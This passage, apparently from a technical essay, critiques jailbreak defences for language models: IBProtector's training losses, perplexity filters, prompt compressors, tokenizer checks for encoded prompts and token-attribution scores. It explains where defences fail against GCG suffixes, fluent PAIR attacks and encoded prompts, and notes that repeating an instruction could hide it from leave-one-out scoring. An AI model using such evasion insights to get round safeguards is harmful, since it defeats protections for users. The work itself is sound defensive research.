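The right-hand side estimates how the loss would change if the embedding moved from the full stop towards the original token. When the draw replaces a token such as "bomb", training therefore still receives a signal about whether restoring it would make the expected response more probable. If the filter deleted the token instead, that position would have no embedding and provide no signal. Deletion would also move every later token forward, which would mix the effect of losing a word with the effect of shifting the rest.

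The effect of a full swap may be quite different from the estimate, because the estimate extrapolates in a straight line between two embeddings, and the target model was never trained on the points in between.

Liu and colleagues replace each removed token with a full stop because the vocabularies of models like LLaMA-2 contain no truly meaningless token. The choice of filler affects how often the model answers harmless questions. Replacing tokens one for one keeps the prompt at its original length and leaves the positions of the removed tokens visible to the target model.

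Training this way requires that the developer can compute gradients through the target model and that the extractor splits text into the same tokens as the target.

### The compactness and continuity losses

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_M + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}})$$

with defaults $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. The informativeness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ stands in for the prediction term of the bottleneck. The compactness loss $\mathcal{L}_M$ stands in for the compression term. It is the sum, over the $T$ tokens of a prompt, of a divergence $d$ that depends only on the token's keep-probability $\pi$ and a target keep-rate $r$, 0.5 by default:

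$$d(\pi) = (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-r} + \pi\ln\frac{\pi}{r}$$

The contribution of a single token, in nats, is as follows.

| Keep-probability | Loss at $r = 0.5$ | Loss at $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 1.758 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 2.225 |

At the default setting, the loss penalizes a probability near 0% of keeping a token exactly as much as a probability near 100%. It is lowest when the filter has a 50% chance of keeping each token. The formula doesn't depend on what the token is, so it pushes the probabilities for "bomb", "the" and a fragment of a GCG suffix towards 50% in the same way.

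This is odd in a term meant to compress, and it conflicts with how the term's designers describe it. The IBProtector paper cites *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author and presents a method for explaining time-series predictions. *TimeX++* starts with a penalty on the number of kept elements and a penalty on the entropy of the mask, which pushes keep-probabilities toward 0 or 1. It then rewrites these penalties as the divergence above. But the divergence contains the entropy with a minus sign, so it rewards the indecision that the original penalty discouraged. At $r = 0.5$, each token's loss is exactly $\ln 2$ minus the entropy of its draw. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the method. It keeps this loss, with $r = 0.5$ for ordinary explanations,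 and still describes it as enforcing "sparsity and determinism".

Any decisiveness in the mask has to come from the informativeness loss. A simplified case shows how the two balance. Suppose keeping a certain token lowers the informativeness loss by $g$ nats, regardless of the other tokens, and set the continuity loss aside. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \frac{g}{\alpha}$$

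With the default settings, a token that lowers the loss by 1 nat gets a keep-probability of 88%, and one that raises it by 1 nat gets 12%. A token with no effect gets 50%.

Under the original objective, the filter should delete that last token, because it adds to the compactness penalty without contributing useful information. IBProtector keeps it half the time, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ also pulls the survival rate of the useful tokens down towards 50%, until the filter is replacing half the prompt at random. This would explain why harmless prompts fared so badly when the compactness term dominated. Lowering $r$ removes more of the useless tokens, but also more of the useful ones. At $r = 0.1$, the token worth 1 nat survives only 45% of the time.

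It is hard to tell how much a trained filter removes in practice. Liu and colleagues found that, on two standard measures of text similarity, filtered prompts were about as close to the originals as prompts in which random masking had altered 10% of the characters. But altering 10% of characters at random changes about 41% of five-letter words. The team's conference slides list measuring the amount of compression as future work.

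The continuity loss is meant to discourage scattered gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2}$$

The continuity loss is close to the average absolute difference between neighbouring keep-probabilities. The published formulas average this loss but sum the compactness loss over all tokens, which makes the continuity loss very weak by comparison. For a prompt of 100 tokens whose keep-probabilities alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, which is about as fragmented as a mask can be, the continuity loss is 0.79 and the compactness loss is 36.8. Liu and colleagues report that varying $\lambda$ made little difference and interpret this as a sign of robustness, but a term this small would make little difference whether or not the method was robust.

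### What the compactness loss bounds

Liu and colleagues present $\mathcal{L}_M$ as an upper bound on $I(X;X_{\text{sub}})$. Their derivation starts from the bound from Alemi and colleagues, which is sound, then replaces the divergence between distributions over filtered texts with a divergence between distributions over masks. They justify this step with a chain in which the prompt determines the mask and the mask determines the filtered text. The data processing inequality would make the step valid if this chain held, but the filtered text also depends directly on the prompt, because it contains the prompt's words.

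The compactness loss bounds $I(X;M)$, the information in the pattern of keeping and replacing, but it doesn't bound the information that the filtered prompt carries about the original. Suppose a one-word prompt is "bake" or "burn" with equal probability, and the filter keeps either word half the time. The keep-probability equals $r$, so the compactness loss is zero. Yet the target model sees the word half the time, so the filtered prompt carries 0.5 bits about the original on average. A hundred independent words of this kind would carry 50 bits, while the supposed upper limit would still be zero.

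Paranjape and colleagues are more careful here. They point out that a mask of all ones is independent of the text and still lets the whole text through, and they guard against this by requiring a rate below one half. IBProtector's default of 0.5 lies just outside the range they allow. Their appendix also contains the missing term. For a filter that treats tokens one at a time, the full divergence is

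$$\mathcal{L}_M + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t \log\frac{1}{q(x_t)}$$

where $q(x_t)$ is the probability that the chosen distribution $Q$ gives to the token itself. For the one-word prompt the extra term is half of 1 bit, which is exactly the information that got through.

Paranjape and colleagues drop this term because it is constant if the keep-probability is uncorrelated with the probability of the text. Assuming no correlation may be a fair approximation for sentences in a film review. The assumption fails for a working prompt filter, because a GCG suffix consists of improbable tokens, which the filter should remove more often than others.

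In one experiment, they let training choose $r$ as well. Without the term in the objective, the selector kept 98% of the sentences in film reviews and 96% in the fact-checking data. With the term, it kept 45% and 14%.

Liu and colleagues changed the compression term because, they argue, the original can favour stop words, such as "the" and "of", over informative words, since stop words have low entropy. They cite *TimeX++*, which gives the example of a series of coin flips followed by a noisy running total. The label depends only on the final total, so the ideal explanation is that one number. But the total is continuous, and reproducing it exactly would take infinitely many bits, so the bottleneck selects the long list of coin flips instead.

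Tokens don't behave quite like this, because a vocabulary of 32,000 limits each one to about 15 bits, so none can require infinitely many. But a milder form of the problem is real. Suppose a rare word uses 10 bits and supplies 1 bit about the right response. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it scores +4, where lower is better, while a stop word that uses 1 bit and supplies nothing scores +0.5. The stop word therefore ranks ahead of the rare word, though an empty prompt, at 0, beats both. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the rare word scores −0.5, the best of the three. The bias comes largely from setting $\alpha$ too high.

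Rare words receive a larger penalty than common ones because of $\log\frac{1}{q(x_t)}$, the same term whose absence breaks the bound. Liu and colleagues removed the stop-word bias by penalizing every token equally, but this also removed the retained text from the compression term. A valid bound would penalize improbable tokens more heavily, including those in gibberish suffixes but also the rare words that often identify the subject of a request.

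IBProtector keeps the prediction half of the bottleneck, since its informativeness loss still rewards text from which the target model can produce the expected response. It replaces the compression half with a target rate for keeping tokens. This still removes some information, because a token that arrives only half the time gives the target model less information than one that always arrives, and Miao and colleagues describe this kind of randomness as a way to block irrelevant content. But at $r = 0.5$, the loss penalizes always removing a token as much as always keeping it, so it lets through half of the tokens the filter would otherwise always remove.

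Achille and Soatto's theorem about nuisances therefore gives IBProtector little support, and the case for the filter depends on experiments. The theorem requires a small $I(X;X_{\text{sub}})$, but a low compactness loss doesn't show that the filter has achieved one.

### The informativeness loss

The remaining loss measures how the frozen target model responds to the filtered prompt $\tilde{X}$:

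$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|}\log p(Y_t\mid \tilde{X}, Y_{<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[f(\tilde{X},Y_{<t})\,\|\,f(X,Y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $Y_t$ is token $t$ of the expected response, $Y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it, and $f$ is the target model's distribution over the next token. The first sum, the cross-entropy, is low when the filtered prompt makes the expected response probable. The second sum is low when the target model's predictions after the filtered prompt stay close to its predictions after the original.

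Liu and colleagues added the divergence to prevent signalling, in which the mask itself encodes the answer, and to protect the quality of ordinary replies. They compare it to a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which keeps a model from drifting too far from its earlier version, although here only the mask can change.

For a harmless question, both sums favour a good answer, because the model already gives one to the unfiltered prompt. For a successful jailbreak prompt they conflict, because the cross-entropy favours a refusal while the divergence favours the harmful answer the model would have given without the filter.

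For the first token of the response, the loss is the same for a perfect defence as for no defence at all. Suppose the expected response opens with "I", as in "I'm sorry", and the model gives that token a probability of 5% after the unfiltered jailbreak prompt. If the filter changes nothing, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ nats and the divergence is zero. If the filter makes the refusal certain, the cross-entropy is zero and the divergence is 3.00 nats. The two losses would also be equal for any other starting probability.

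The loss is lowest between them. With a starting probability of 5%, it reaches its minimum of 1.47 nats when the filtered prompt gives the refusal token a probability of about 40%. With a starting probability of 1%, that probability is about 28%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the target model always picks its most probable token, so with the refusal token at 40%, it might well begin with "Sure" instead.

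The training objective doesn't have to produce such half-measures. The filter can only choose among masks, and the ones that break an attack may push the model most of the way to a refusal. The conflict also mostly ends once the response begins with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", because the model will then probably continue the refusal after either prompt, keeping the divergence small for the remaining tokens. Liu and colleagues report large falls in attack success. Still, a mask that raised the probability of the first refusal token from 5% to 99% would reduce the loss at that token only from 3.00 nats to 2.92, a small incentive to stop an attack. Applying the divergence only to harmless prompts would remove the conflict, but it would also remove the guard against signalling on the attacks.

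### A version for closed models

A developer who protects a model through an API can't compute gradients through it and may not know how it splits text into tokens. They can still use an extractor trained on an open model, but Liu and colleagues warn that the full stops may look more unfamiliar to a model the extractor wasn't trained with. For this situation they propose reinforcement learning, which needs only the model's responses:

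$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(Y;\hat{Y})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\phi(X)\,\|\,p_\phi^{\text{ref}}(X)\big] - \alpha(\mathcal{L}_M + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}})$$

The extractor, with parameters $\phi$, filters a prompt, and the closed model returns a response $\hat{Y}$. The reward $\rho$ measures how similar $\hat{Y}$ is to the expected response $Y$. Liu and colleagues suggest using the cosine similarity between the two responses' sentence embeddings. The term weighted by $\beta$ keeps the extractor close to a reference version of itself.

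The published formula for the reward begins with a minus sign. Maximising it as printed would train the filter to produce responses unlike the expected ones, so the sign is presumably a mistake. The reward's general-purpose similarity measure also may not separate a refusal that names the topic from a harmful answer on the same topic as sharply as a defence needs, because the two share much of their vocabulary.

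Liu and colleagues didn't test this version. They explain that recorded attacks rarely succeeded against the closed models they tried and that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data. Each training example would also require at least one call to the closed model, whereas the version for open models needs only 1,200 prompts and less than half an hour of computing.

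## Scoring tokens by how predictable they are

A program can score tokens by predictability using only a language model, ranking them by the probabilities the model assigns. Training IBProtector, by contrast, requires an extractor, a target model and an expected response for every prompt.

### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

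$$s(x_t) = -\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might have come next. The surprisal of a phrase is the sum over its tokens. Perplexity converts the average surprisal of a text back into a number of options:

$$\text{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} s(x_t)}$$

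A perplexity of 1,000 means about 10 bits per token, as if each token came from a fair draw among 1,000 options.

Both numbers depend on the model and the context. The word "bomb" might score 8 bits on its first appearance in a story and 1 bit on its fifth, because by then it is easy to predict from the story.

### Compressors drop predictable tokens

Developers who shorten long prompts to save computing time remove predictable text. *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compressor named Selective Context. A small language model computes the surprisal of every token, one sentence at a time. The program then joins tokens into phrases, adds up their surprisals and keeps the phrases above a chosen percentile. Summing favours long phrases, so a phrase of three tokens at 3 bits each outranks a single token at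 8 bits.

Selective Context deletes predictable text, on the reasoning that a model can fill in what it could have predicted. Removing half the content cut memory use by 36% and inference time by 32%. BERTScore, which compares the new answers with answers to the full text by meaning, fell only from 0.909 to 0.887. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, fell further, from 0.347 to 0.179. In a separate comparison with half the content removed, Selective Context scored 0.350 on BLEU and random deletion scored 0.283. With 80% removed, the scores were almost equal, at 0.160 and 0.156.

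*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) refined the idea by compressing the prompt in segments of 100 tokens. It scores each segment after the shortened versions of the earlier ones, so a token's score doesn't depend on words that have already been deleted. It also starts with keep-rates of 85% for instructions and 90% for questions, and makes most of its cuts in the worked examples. The researchers set those rates by hand because instructions and questions directly affect the answer, and surprisal doesn't measure that effect.

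*LongLLMLingua* (2023), a follow-up for long documents, states the premise that removing low-perplexity tokens should barely affect a model's understanding. *The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) found an exception in a small sample of 723 tokens. Code syntax had 79 times the perplexity of ordinary content words, so compression kept it. Numbers in maths problems had only 0.79 times the perplexity of the text around them, so compression tended to drop them. A number is fairly predictable after "Tom has", for example, but the answer depends on which number it is.

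Johnson also restored function signatures, which give a function's name and inputs, to compressed programming prompts. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 5.3% to 39.3%. Those few tokens mattered because the tests call the function by name.

Later compressors moved away from surprisal. LLMLingua-2 uses a classifier trained to select which tokens to keep (Kummer et al., 2026, *Prompt Compression in the Wild*). But training for general compression doesn't teach a model to find harmful requests. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where the wording of a jailbreak prompt distracts LLMLingua-2.

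### Perplexity filters reject unpredictable text

Because GCG suffixes are hard to predict, defenders use a filter that blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jiang and colleagues note that high perplexity is a warning in methods for detecting unusual text, whereas in LLMLingua it is a sign that a token is influential.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two versions of the filter, one that averages over the whole prompt and one that checks it in windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests, so that only text added to a request would trigger the filter. Across five models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the first version and none passed the second.

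Windows help because averaging over a long prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens at 4 bits each and a 20-token suffix at 15 bits each. The whole prompt averages 5.1 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 34, compared with a perplexity of 16 without the suffix. A ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 32,768.

Averaged over the models, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter wrongly flagged 8.9%. With one model, Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one harmless query in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

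### Why neither ranking measures relevance

Given three tokens from a GCG prompt and an assumed probability for each, a compressor keeps the token with the highest surprisal, while a filter that edits prompts removes it.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Compressor | Editing filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function word, such as "the" | 1/2 | 1 bit | Removes | Keeps |
| Harmful content word, such as "bomb" | 1/256 | 8 bits | Removes | Keeps |
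| Gibberish suffix token | 1/32,768 | 15 bits | Keeps | Removes |

The compressor deletes the request and keeps the attack. The editing filter handles this prompt correctly, but it would also delete any other 15-bit token, such as a rare surname, a variable name in code or a Welsh word in an English sentence. If a user asked for a translation of that Welsh word, the filter would delete the word the answer depends on. Removing more unpredictable tokens would leave mostly function words, much like the stop-word bias that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid in IBProtector.

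Surprisal can't measure relevance because the response $y$ doesn't appear in its formula. The information a token gives about a particular response is the amount by which its surprisal falls once the response is known:

$$i(x_t;y) = s(x_t) - s(x_t\mid y), \qquad s(x_t\mid y) = -\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t},y)$$

Suppose a refusal and an answer are equally likely before the word "bomb" appears, and the word raises the probability of a refusal to 90%. It gives 0.85 bits of information in favour of refusing. The other 7.15 bits of its surprisal only identify which word it is. A suffix token that is equally common in prompts to refuse and prompts to answer gives no information about the decision, even if its surprisal is 15 bits.

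The formula partly supports the compressors. Surprisal is never negative, so $i(x_t;y)$ cannot exceed $s(x_t)$, and a token that was almost certain to appear can add almost nothing in favour of any response. But this is only an upper bound, and a 1-bit token can settle an evenly balanced decision if it appears in every prompt that should be refused and in no others. The word "not" may be easy to predict and still reverse the meaning of a request.

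### Tests on fluent and encoded attacks

PAIR and other prompt-level attacks produce ordinary sentences, so their perplexity is ordinary too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's report on attacks hidden in retrieved text, found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against Beam Search, which produces unreadable strings, but poorly against Actor Critic, which produces readable ones. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also set off false alarms, according to the report.

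More recently, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found in *Breaking the Assumptions* that a perplexity filter detected none of 100 fluent jailbreak prompts. They collected the prompts mostly from public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Scoring the prompts at five thresholds gave 3,000 records, about 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

The mean attack success rate was 11.53% with the filter and 13.33% without it, even though the filter blocked nothing. The difference therefore presumably reflects variation between runs. The rate fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4. Differences of this size in other small tests of filters may also be noise.

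Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, used a wider mix of five attacks and counted an attack as successful if any attempt within a fixed number of queries worked. A perplexity filter reduced attack success by an average of 19.2% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. It also lowered a measure of answer quality by 8.9% on three other models.

Prompt Guard, a small trained classifier, reduced attack success by 54.0% and answer quality by only 0.8%. It did much worse in the tests by Mia and colleagues, where it refused every harmless prompt. Perplexity still caught some attacks that trained guards missed. Adding it to Prompt Guard and a second, much larger guard raised the reduction in attack success from 82.3% to 87.2% and the loss of answer quality from 7.0% to 9.6%.

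A tokenizer can detect some disguised prompts without a language model, because it encodes common strings as single tokens but splits rare ones into short pieces. In *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, but 294 after a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. The paper's filter flags text whose average is below a threshold of about 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer.

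Researchers applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts: the Caesar cipher, Base64, binary, reversed text and "leetspeak", which swaps letters for similar-looking digits. With four tokenizers, the filter separated encoded from ordinary prompts with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts, so accuracy on new data may be lower. Like encoded text, Chinese and Arabic produce few characters per token, so the filter needs a second tokenizer to recognise them.

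This accuracy is for detecting encoded text, harmful or not. A fluent jailbreak prompt has a normal number of characters per token. A GCG suffix may too, because GCG builds suffixes from tokens in the model's vocabulary, many of which are whole words.

### Why mutual information between texts is hard to estimate

A better score would measure $i(x_t;y)$ or its average, the mutual information. A developer can estimate mutual information by counting when the variables have few possible values, but counting fails on whole prompts. If no prompt in IBProtector's training set appears twice, each one has a single recorded decision, so knowing the prompt seems to remove all uncertainty about the decision. The estimate is then 0.918 bits, the full entropy of the decision in that dataset, and it would be the same if someone shuffled the decisions at random.

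*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula for the number of examples needed to estimate a joint distribution accurately. For one yes-or-no feature and a decision to refuse or answer, about 1,130 examples guarantee with 95% confidence that the total error in the four probabilities is below 0.1. If the feature is instead one token from a vocabulary of 32,000, the same guarantee requires about 8.9 million examples.

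McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every estimation method. Suppose a method takes $N$ independent samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then for any distribution and $N \ge 50$, with probability at least 96%, the number it returns is at most

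$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

For 1,200 examples the ceiling is about 19.2 nats, or 28 bits. A related theorem gives a lower ceiling of $\ln N$, about 7.1 nats for as many examples, when the developer knows the joint distribution exactly but can only sample from the two separate distributions. McAllester and Stratos call that setting awkward.

The limit exists because a small sample can't show how many different texts there are. If 1,200 sampled prompts are all different, they could have come from an almost endless supply, or from a pool of 100 million equally likely prompts, where the chance of any repeat in the sample is under 1%. The pool has an entropy of 18.4 nats, and the mutual information between a prompt and anything else can't exceed the prompt's entropy. A method that is reliable for every distribution must allow for the second possibility, so it can't guarantee much more than 18.4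 nats of mutual information.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. This limit affects the information a filtered prompt retains about the original, which can run to hundreds of bits, but not a decision to refuse or answer, which contains at most 1 bit. Assumptions about the distribution could avoid the limit, but someone would have to justify them for prompts that attackers write.

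Estimates without a guarantee can still be useful. McAllester and Stratos estimate the mutual information between paired texts by training one model to predict a text by itself and another to predict it from its partner, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. This gave 55 bits for English–German sentence pairs and 120 bits for pairs of related news articles. Their theorem implies that guaranteeing the 120 bits would take at least $10^{17}$ pairs. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The method gave slightly negative values for randomly shuffled pairs, although mutual information can't be negative.

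### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the quantity instead of looking for a better estimator. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. They specify a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction models and measure how much the best of them gains from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

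The first term is the lowest average loss without the input (its absence is written $\varnothing$), and the second is the lowest average loss with it. The family must include functions that ignore the input, so the result is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But the encrypted message has almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code, and decrypting it creates some. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that reversible re-encoding changes nothing if the family contains every function, but can matter a great deal if the family is limited. Creating usable information this way doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, as *Data Checklist* (2024)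 explains, because processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

The same reasoning explains how deleting a suffix can help. In the earlier example, half of all prompts are harmful and, independently, half have a suffix. Suppose a model gives the correct decision a probability of 90%, except on harmful prompts with a suffix, where it gives 10%, and the family contains only this model and the option of ignoring the prompt. Ignoring the prompt and guessing at even odds gives a loss of 1 bit, while reading the prompts gives an average loss of 0.94 bits, so the usable information is 0.06 bits. Deleting every suffix lowers the model's average loss to 0.15 bits and raises the usable information to 0.85 bits, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

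*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples, which can be negative when the model would do better by ignoring the input. For a harmful prompt, the value here is −2.32 bits with a suffix and +0.85 bits without it.

IBProtector's cross-entropy loss already measures something close to this, and a developer can estimate such a loss from samples. If the model's probabilities for refusing stay between 1% and 99%, the average loss over 1,200 independent examples is within about 0.26 bits of its true value with 95% confidence, according to a standard bound that McAllester and Stratos give. The guarantee is looser when the developer searches a whole family of models for the best one. Under the same conditions, the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove is at least 0.94 bits even at 90% confidence, which is almost as much information as the decision contains.

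Measuring information relative to a model also has drawbacks. Achille and Soatto's theorem that compression removes nuisances no longer applies, because it relies on the data processing inequality, which usable information doesn't obey. The measured amount of information also depends on the chosen family of models. Xu and colleagues warn that a complex family can overfit the sample, while a simple one can miss a real relationship.

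A prompt filter can misjudge tokens when the model that scores them isn't the target model. A small scorer that can't decode Base64 would score an encoded harmful request as having no usable information, even if the target model could decode and answer it. Zychlinski and Kainan describe the same mismatch between guard models and the models they protect. A score is therefore valid only for the model used to compute it, so a developer who replaces the target model has to recompute the scores.

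## Scoring tokens by their effect on the model's decision

Unlike surprisal, attribution scores take the response into account. They measure or estimate how changing a token affects the target model's output. Researchers designed most of these scores to explain models, but a filter can also use them to choose which tokens to remove. Among jailbreak defences, Token Highlighter selects tokens by gradients and RobustKV selects them by attention weights.

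### Four kinds of score

The program needs a single number for the output. The examples here use the refusal probability $R(x)$, the probability that the target model refuses prompt $x$.

| Score | Work for a 400-token prompt | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 401 runs | Output probabilities |
| Gradient | One run forwards and one backwards | Parameters |
| Attention | One run | Internal attention weights |
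| Learned mask | One run of the extractor, after training | Gradients and tokenizer during training, none afterwards |

Leave-one-out deletes a token and measures the change:

$$s_t = R(x) - R(x_{-t})$$

where $x_{-t}$ is the prompt without token $t$. A word that makes the model refuse gets a positive score, and a suffix token that suppresses refusal gets a negative one, which marks it for deletion. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, use the same formula but measure the probability of whatever the model originally predicted. After a successful jailbreak that would be the harmful answer, so a filter might protect the suffix.

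A gradient score estimates the effect of removing a token without the separate runs. It is the dot product of the token's embedding and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. On the models that Feng and colleagues tested, it picked the same words for removal as the full calculation. But the estimate is linear, so it is inaccurate where the output has levelled off. Suppose "bomb" adds 8 to the log-odds of refusal and the rest of the prompt leaves the odds even. Deleting the word lowers the refusal probability from 99.97% to 50%, but the gradient score gives a fall of only 0.27 percentage points. The output is just as flat when the refusal probability is near zero, as it is after a successful jailbreak.

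Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied it to a request for a bomb tutorial. In a model trained to reason before answering, most of the attribution fell on "Write", "detailed", "tutorial" and a newline. The word "bomb" received much less than in an ordinary instruction-tuned model. These scores may accurately describe why the model starts to comply, but they are a poor guide for a filter, which could keep the words asking for a tutorial and drop its subject. The result also depends on how the scores are interpreted, because the first harmful word still ranked higher in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones.

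In each layer, a language model updates a token's vector with a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors, using positive weights that sum to 1. A prompt token's attention score is the average weight that the response's tokens give it, so the program must generate or supply a response first. The weight shows how much of a token enters the mixture, but not whether the token pushes the model towards refusing or answering.

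Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) developed *AttnTrace*, a method for tracing an output to the passages that caused it. They found that attention weight gathers on a few tokens, such as full stops, and suspect that models use these positions to collect information about the sentence. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this by looking for the smallest set of changes to a model's internal vectors that restores a refusal. In early layers, the changes fell mostly on the request's tokens and were no more concentrated on words than on punctuation. In middle layers, they shifted towards punctuation and the formatting tokens that follow the request. A high weight on a full stop may therefore reflect the sentence before it, and a filter that kept the full stop but deleted the sentence would lose that information.

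A learned mask, such as IBProtector's, requires most of its computation during training. The trained extractor then masks each new prompt without checking how the target model responds, so it can miss words whose importance wasn't evident in the training prompts.

### Words that are redundant or act together

Suppose a prompt contains "bomb" and "explosive", and either word is enough for the model to detect the danger. Another prompt contains "kill" and "neighbour", and the model detects the danger only if both words are present. The model refuses with 98% probability if it detects the danger and 2% if it doesn't.

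| | "bomb" and "explosive" | "kill" and "neighbour" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal probability with both words | 98% | 98% |
| With either word alone | 98% | 2% |
| With neither | 2% | 2% |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0 points | 96 points |
| Effect of adding each word by itself | 96 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value of each word | 48 points | 48 points |

Leave-one-out gives "bomb" and "explosive" scores of zero because, when one is removed, the other still triggers the refusal. A filter that removes every zero-scoring token removes both, and the refusal probability drops to 2%. Testing each word by itself solves this case but gives zero to both "kill" and "neighbour".

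The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to the prompt. In the first prompt, whichever word comes first adds 96 points and the other adds nothing. In the second prompt, only the later word adds anything. Each of the four words averages 48 points, so the scores don't show that one word is redundant in the first prompt but both are needed in the second. Scores also shrink as the number of synonyms grows. If any one of ten words is enough, each gets 9.6 points, and a filter with a cut-off of 10 deletes them all.

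A filter therefore has to evaluate tokens that are redundant or act together as a set, rather than rank them one by one. IBProtector's training loss depends on the whole mask, so the extractor could learn that one synonym is enough. But it decides whether to keep each token independently, so if "bomb" and "explosive" each have a 50% chance of staying, it deletes both a quarter of the time.

Redundancy causes large errors in practice. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents and tried to find the 100-word passages containing it. Across three datasets, only 17% to 21% of the passages that leave-one-out selected were correct. Shapley values reached 68% to 79% but took 7 to 17 minutes per document. Testing each passage alone reached 94% to 98% because every copy was sufficient by itself. A gradient score reached only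 5% to 8%. The study scored passages rather than tokens, so the percentages may not carry over to short prompts, but an attacker could use the same repetition to hide text from leave-one-out.

Repetition dilutes attention scores too. If one token among 100 has a raw attention score 5 higher than the rest, it receives 60% of the weight. If ten tokens have that higher score, each receives about 9%. AttnTrace reduces the dilution by scoring random subsets of the passages, which contain fewer copies, and by averaging only the highest-weighted tokens in each passage. On one dataset, 95% of AttnTrace's selections were correct, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds, while TracLLM took more than 100.

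*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scores groups of words directly. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, but masking "never" alone changes the model's output to negative. SPEX runs the model on chosen masks and searches for the few groups that explain most of the variation in its output. It handles about 1,000 words or sentences, while earlier methods for scoring groups stopped at around 20. It also predicted outputs under new masks up to 20% better than single-word scores did. With the published settings, an input of 1,000 words needs roughly 38,000 runs of the model, far too many for a filter that has to process every prompt. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims to reduce that number.

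Even a crude search over sets of words can beat a ranking of individual words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) usually allowed each method 1,000 runs to find a small set of words that preserved a classifier's prediction. Random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best one, beat LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs under random masks, in 9 of 10 comparisons. The only method that consistently did better than random search started from random sets and improved them step by step.

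### When the output stays the same but the meaning is gone

Another way to handle redundancy is to recompute the scores after every deletion. Once "bomb" is deleted, "explosive" scores 96 points and is kept. For a prompt of 400 tokens, this can take about 80,000 model runs with leave-one-out, but about 400 with gradients.

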